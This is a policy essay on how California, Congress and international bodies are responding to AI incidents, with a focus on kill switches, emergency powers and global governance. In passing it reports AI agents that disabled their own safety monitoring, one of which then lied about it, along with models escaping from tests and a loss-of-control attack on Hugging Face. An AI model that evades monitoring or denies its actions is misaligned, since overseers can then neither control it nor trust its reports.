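California acted sooner, on 18 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in response to several incidents. He named only one, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. He gave experts two months to recommend stronger laws and asked them to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

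Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he later revived parts of it because of alarm over rogue AI. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that incidents increase demand for control, because the same politician changed his mind about much the same idea. But AI had also become far more capable in those two years, and Newsom was widely expected to run for president.

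One of Newsom's requests, modest and probably overdue, was to expand California's existing legal definition of "critical safety incidents" to include a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack. Earlier reporting gives defenders more time without restricting anyone's use of AI. Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach three months after it happened, and the country could have used that time.

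The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that the state, not the companies, should set minimum safety standards, and that independent testers should check models during training, development and use. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited flaws elsewhere. The proposed cap is based more on a forecast than on these incidents, namely that people could lose sight of how AI develops and then lose control of it.

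None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom did sign two related California laws in September. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

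Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. It would be narrower than the federal ban in June because the company could act first and the legislature would have debated the power in advance. Its limits would still depend on how the law was written. A shutdown would be much harder to abuse if it lapsed after a week without court confirmation than if it continued until the governor chose to end it.

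OpenAI's later cases are harder to connect with any government action. On 20 October the company described two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). California published its recommendations four weeks later, but its announcement refers to a different problem, models that escaped from tests.

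### What is Congress considering?

Newsom said in September that the federal government had "done nothing". This was only slightly unfair. The White House had a "morally binding" accord with AI companies that month, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, but a company that broke it would presumably face no legal penalty. Kornbluh also lists several proposals that members of Congress have made:

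- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the biggest AI companies maintain a way to switch off their strongest models.
- Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require companies to report safety incidents. Testers assigned by the government would check models before release or wide internal use, and developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen.
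- Senator Mark Kelly would have scientific, military, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as laboratories have biosafety levels.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban recursive self-improvement.

Other ideas are at an even earlier stage. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, was still only an outline on 19 November.

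Sanders went furthest, telling the Senate on 2 December that AI "is a national emergency" and calling for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He mainly cited warnings from leading researchers that AI could escape human control. He plans to reintroduce his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026). The act would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to stop developing advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements.

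Only the president can declare a national emergency. A declaration would give Trump, who has said that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, well over a hundred special powers. Sanders used the language of emergency but asked Congress to pass a law rather than asking for emergency powers. Such language can still do harm if it persuades legislators to skip debate, as Dagan and Benvenisty observed in countries where democracy declined. But the bill has to wait until 2027, which leaves plenty of time for debate.

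### Does the world need an AI crisis?

All of these measures are national or local, but AI companies compete across borders. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis. The United States, home to many of the leading companies, prefers to shield them from regulation. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Neither country has much reason to sign a binding agreement while the consequences of doing nothing look small.

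A crisis could make that cost obvious. It would also leave less time for decisions and weaken the people who normally block them. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had held up, and to the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks.

They think the financial response was fast because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, the necessary institutions already existed, and officials had the authority to act quickly. An AI crisis might lack the first two conditions. A rogue agent could cripple one country's banks and leave its rival's untouched. Governments might also disagree about what had happened, since even OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why its agents had weakened their monitoring.

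Wilkinson and colleagues mostly cite crises that did produce new rules, so their examples can't show how often that happens. They accept that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale. Governments also sometimes act without a crisis. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. That was much easier than limiting AI, because few countries had much to lose by giving up the lasers.

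They also write that authority tends to concentrate "temporarily" in a crisis. Past wars and states of emergency give good reason to doubt that it is temporary. Even in the financial crisis, critics complained that the response had entrenched unelected experts, and poorer countries had to live with rules they had barely influenced. Still, an institution can outlast a crisis without holding unchecked power. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, still exists and can only make recommendations.

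If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, a world protected well enough to avoid an AI crisis may also miss its best chance of a global agreement. They don't want a crisis, though, and most of their recommendations would be useful without one. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree which risks are unacceptable, keep lines of communication open with rivals, and give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also want the conditions for using crisis powers set beforehand, and those powers made answerable to democratic institutions.

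### Emergency powers without an emergency

Frazier (2026) fears that worry about catastrophic AI will make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened (*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a Cato Institute post). The June export ban comes close to what he describes. It restricted a technology before anyone had reported harm, burdened a huge number of customers who had done nothing wrong, and relied on a letter rather than new legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan use much the same three features to identify an extraordinary power.

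However, the Commerce Department didn't use an emergency law, so stricter limits on emergency powers would not have stopped it, just as Ackerman's scheme would not have stopped the American phone-records programme. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, argues that the president has no legal basis for vetting models before release, because Congress did not write the Defense Production Act and similar emergency laws for that purpose. But in June the government used another law to withdraw a model after release.

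It also matters whether officials are creating a power or using it. If a dangerous AI had already escaped, there might be no time to pass a law allowing anyone to shut it down. A legislature can create that power in advance but forbid its use until a specific event occurs, such as a company refusing to contain an escaped agent. This would answer most of Frazier's worry about a shutdown power, but not his worry about a pause based on forecasts, which would begin before any such event.

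Kornbluh fears nearly the opposite, that democratic government is too slow to control AI at all. She notes that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties and firm deadlines into law. If an agency missed a deadline, default rules would take effect automatically, as they did under US hazardous waste law. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules.

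This is a good way to act quickly while limiting the executive's discretion. A president could not block the rules by doing nothing, and would have less excuse for inventing new powers. But Congress would have to write the default rules years before anyone used them, and by then they might be as outdated as the cost threshold in the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed.

Kornbluh also points out how little the government spends on understanding AI. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. A larger centre might have established within days whether the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered, before the department cut off access to the model. Governments that can't measure a danger well are more likely to either ignore it or ban something.

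### Did good cyber-defences reduce calls for control?

Cyberattacks should be a favourable case for the idea that protection reduces demand for control, because the protection already exists. In late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency may not have seen the most skilful attacks, which are the hardest to detect.

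An earlier attack suggests that governments sometimes respond with defence alone. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, governments afterwards strengthened their cybersecurity agencies and clarified which attacks they considered unacceptable. They placed no lasting restrictions on ordinary people's computers.

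During the attack, some NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, switched off their own systems as an emergency precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Better preparation would have made these shutdowns unnecessary, much as testing let South Korea avoid a national lockdown.

The events of 2026 are less encouraging evidence that protection reduces pressure for restrictions. Trump's order of 2 June combined new defences with voluntary testing, which looks like the pattern Buterin would predict. But Trump kept the testing voluntary to protect American companies' lead, not because he trusted the defences, and the export ban followed ten days later. California proposed its shutdown power six days before the British agency's statement, so the statement can't have influenced the proposal. Sanders still wanted a pause when he spoke eight days after the statement.

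This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that protection reduces pressure for restrictions. California and Sanders were mostly worried about AI that acts against its makers' wishes, whereas the British agency was describing criminals who use AI. Installing software updates promptly protects a hospital from both kinds of attacker, but it does not restore control of an escaped model. Good cyber-defences might therefore reduce calls to restrict hackers' tools without affecting calls for a kill switch.

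Defences also have to be in use before they can reassure anyone. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attacks on the organisations that follow it, and 60% of organisations do. If attackers choose their targets at random and the other organisations stop nothing, 43% of attacks succeed, compared with 5% if every organisation followed good practice. Voters who keep reading about stolen data have no particular reason to be comforted that the victims could have prevented the thefts.

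Polls show strong demand for control of AI, but they don't measure what would reduce that demand. In October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

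Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans don't believe Congress is doing enough to regulate AI, though Faisal's report of the speech doesn't name the poll. He added that 46 of the 47 communities that had voted on data centres chose to halt or limit construction. Those votes are weaker evidence of fear about catastrophe, because people also object to data centres over noise, water and electricity bills.

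None of these figures shows whether people would want less control if they felt better protected. Pollsters could test this cheaply by telling a random half of their respondents what the National Cyber Security Centre had found, then asking everyone whether the government should be able to switch off an AI model.
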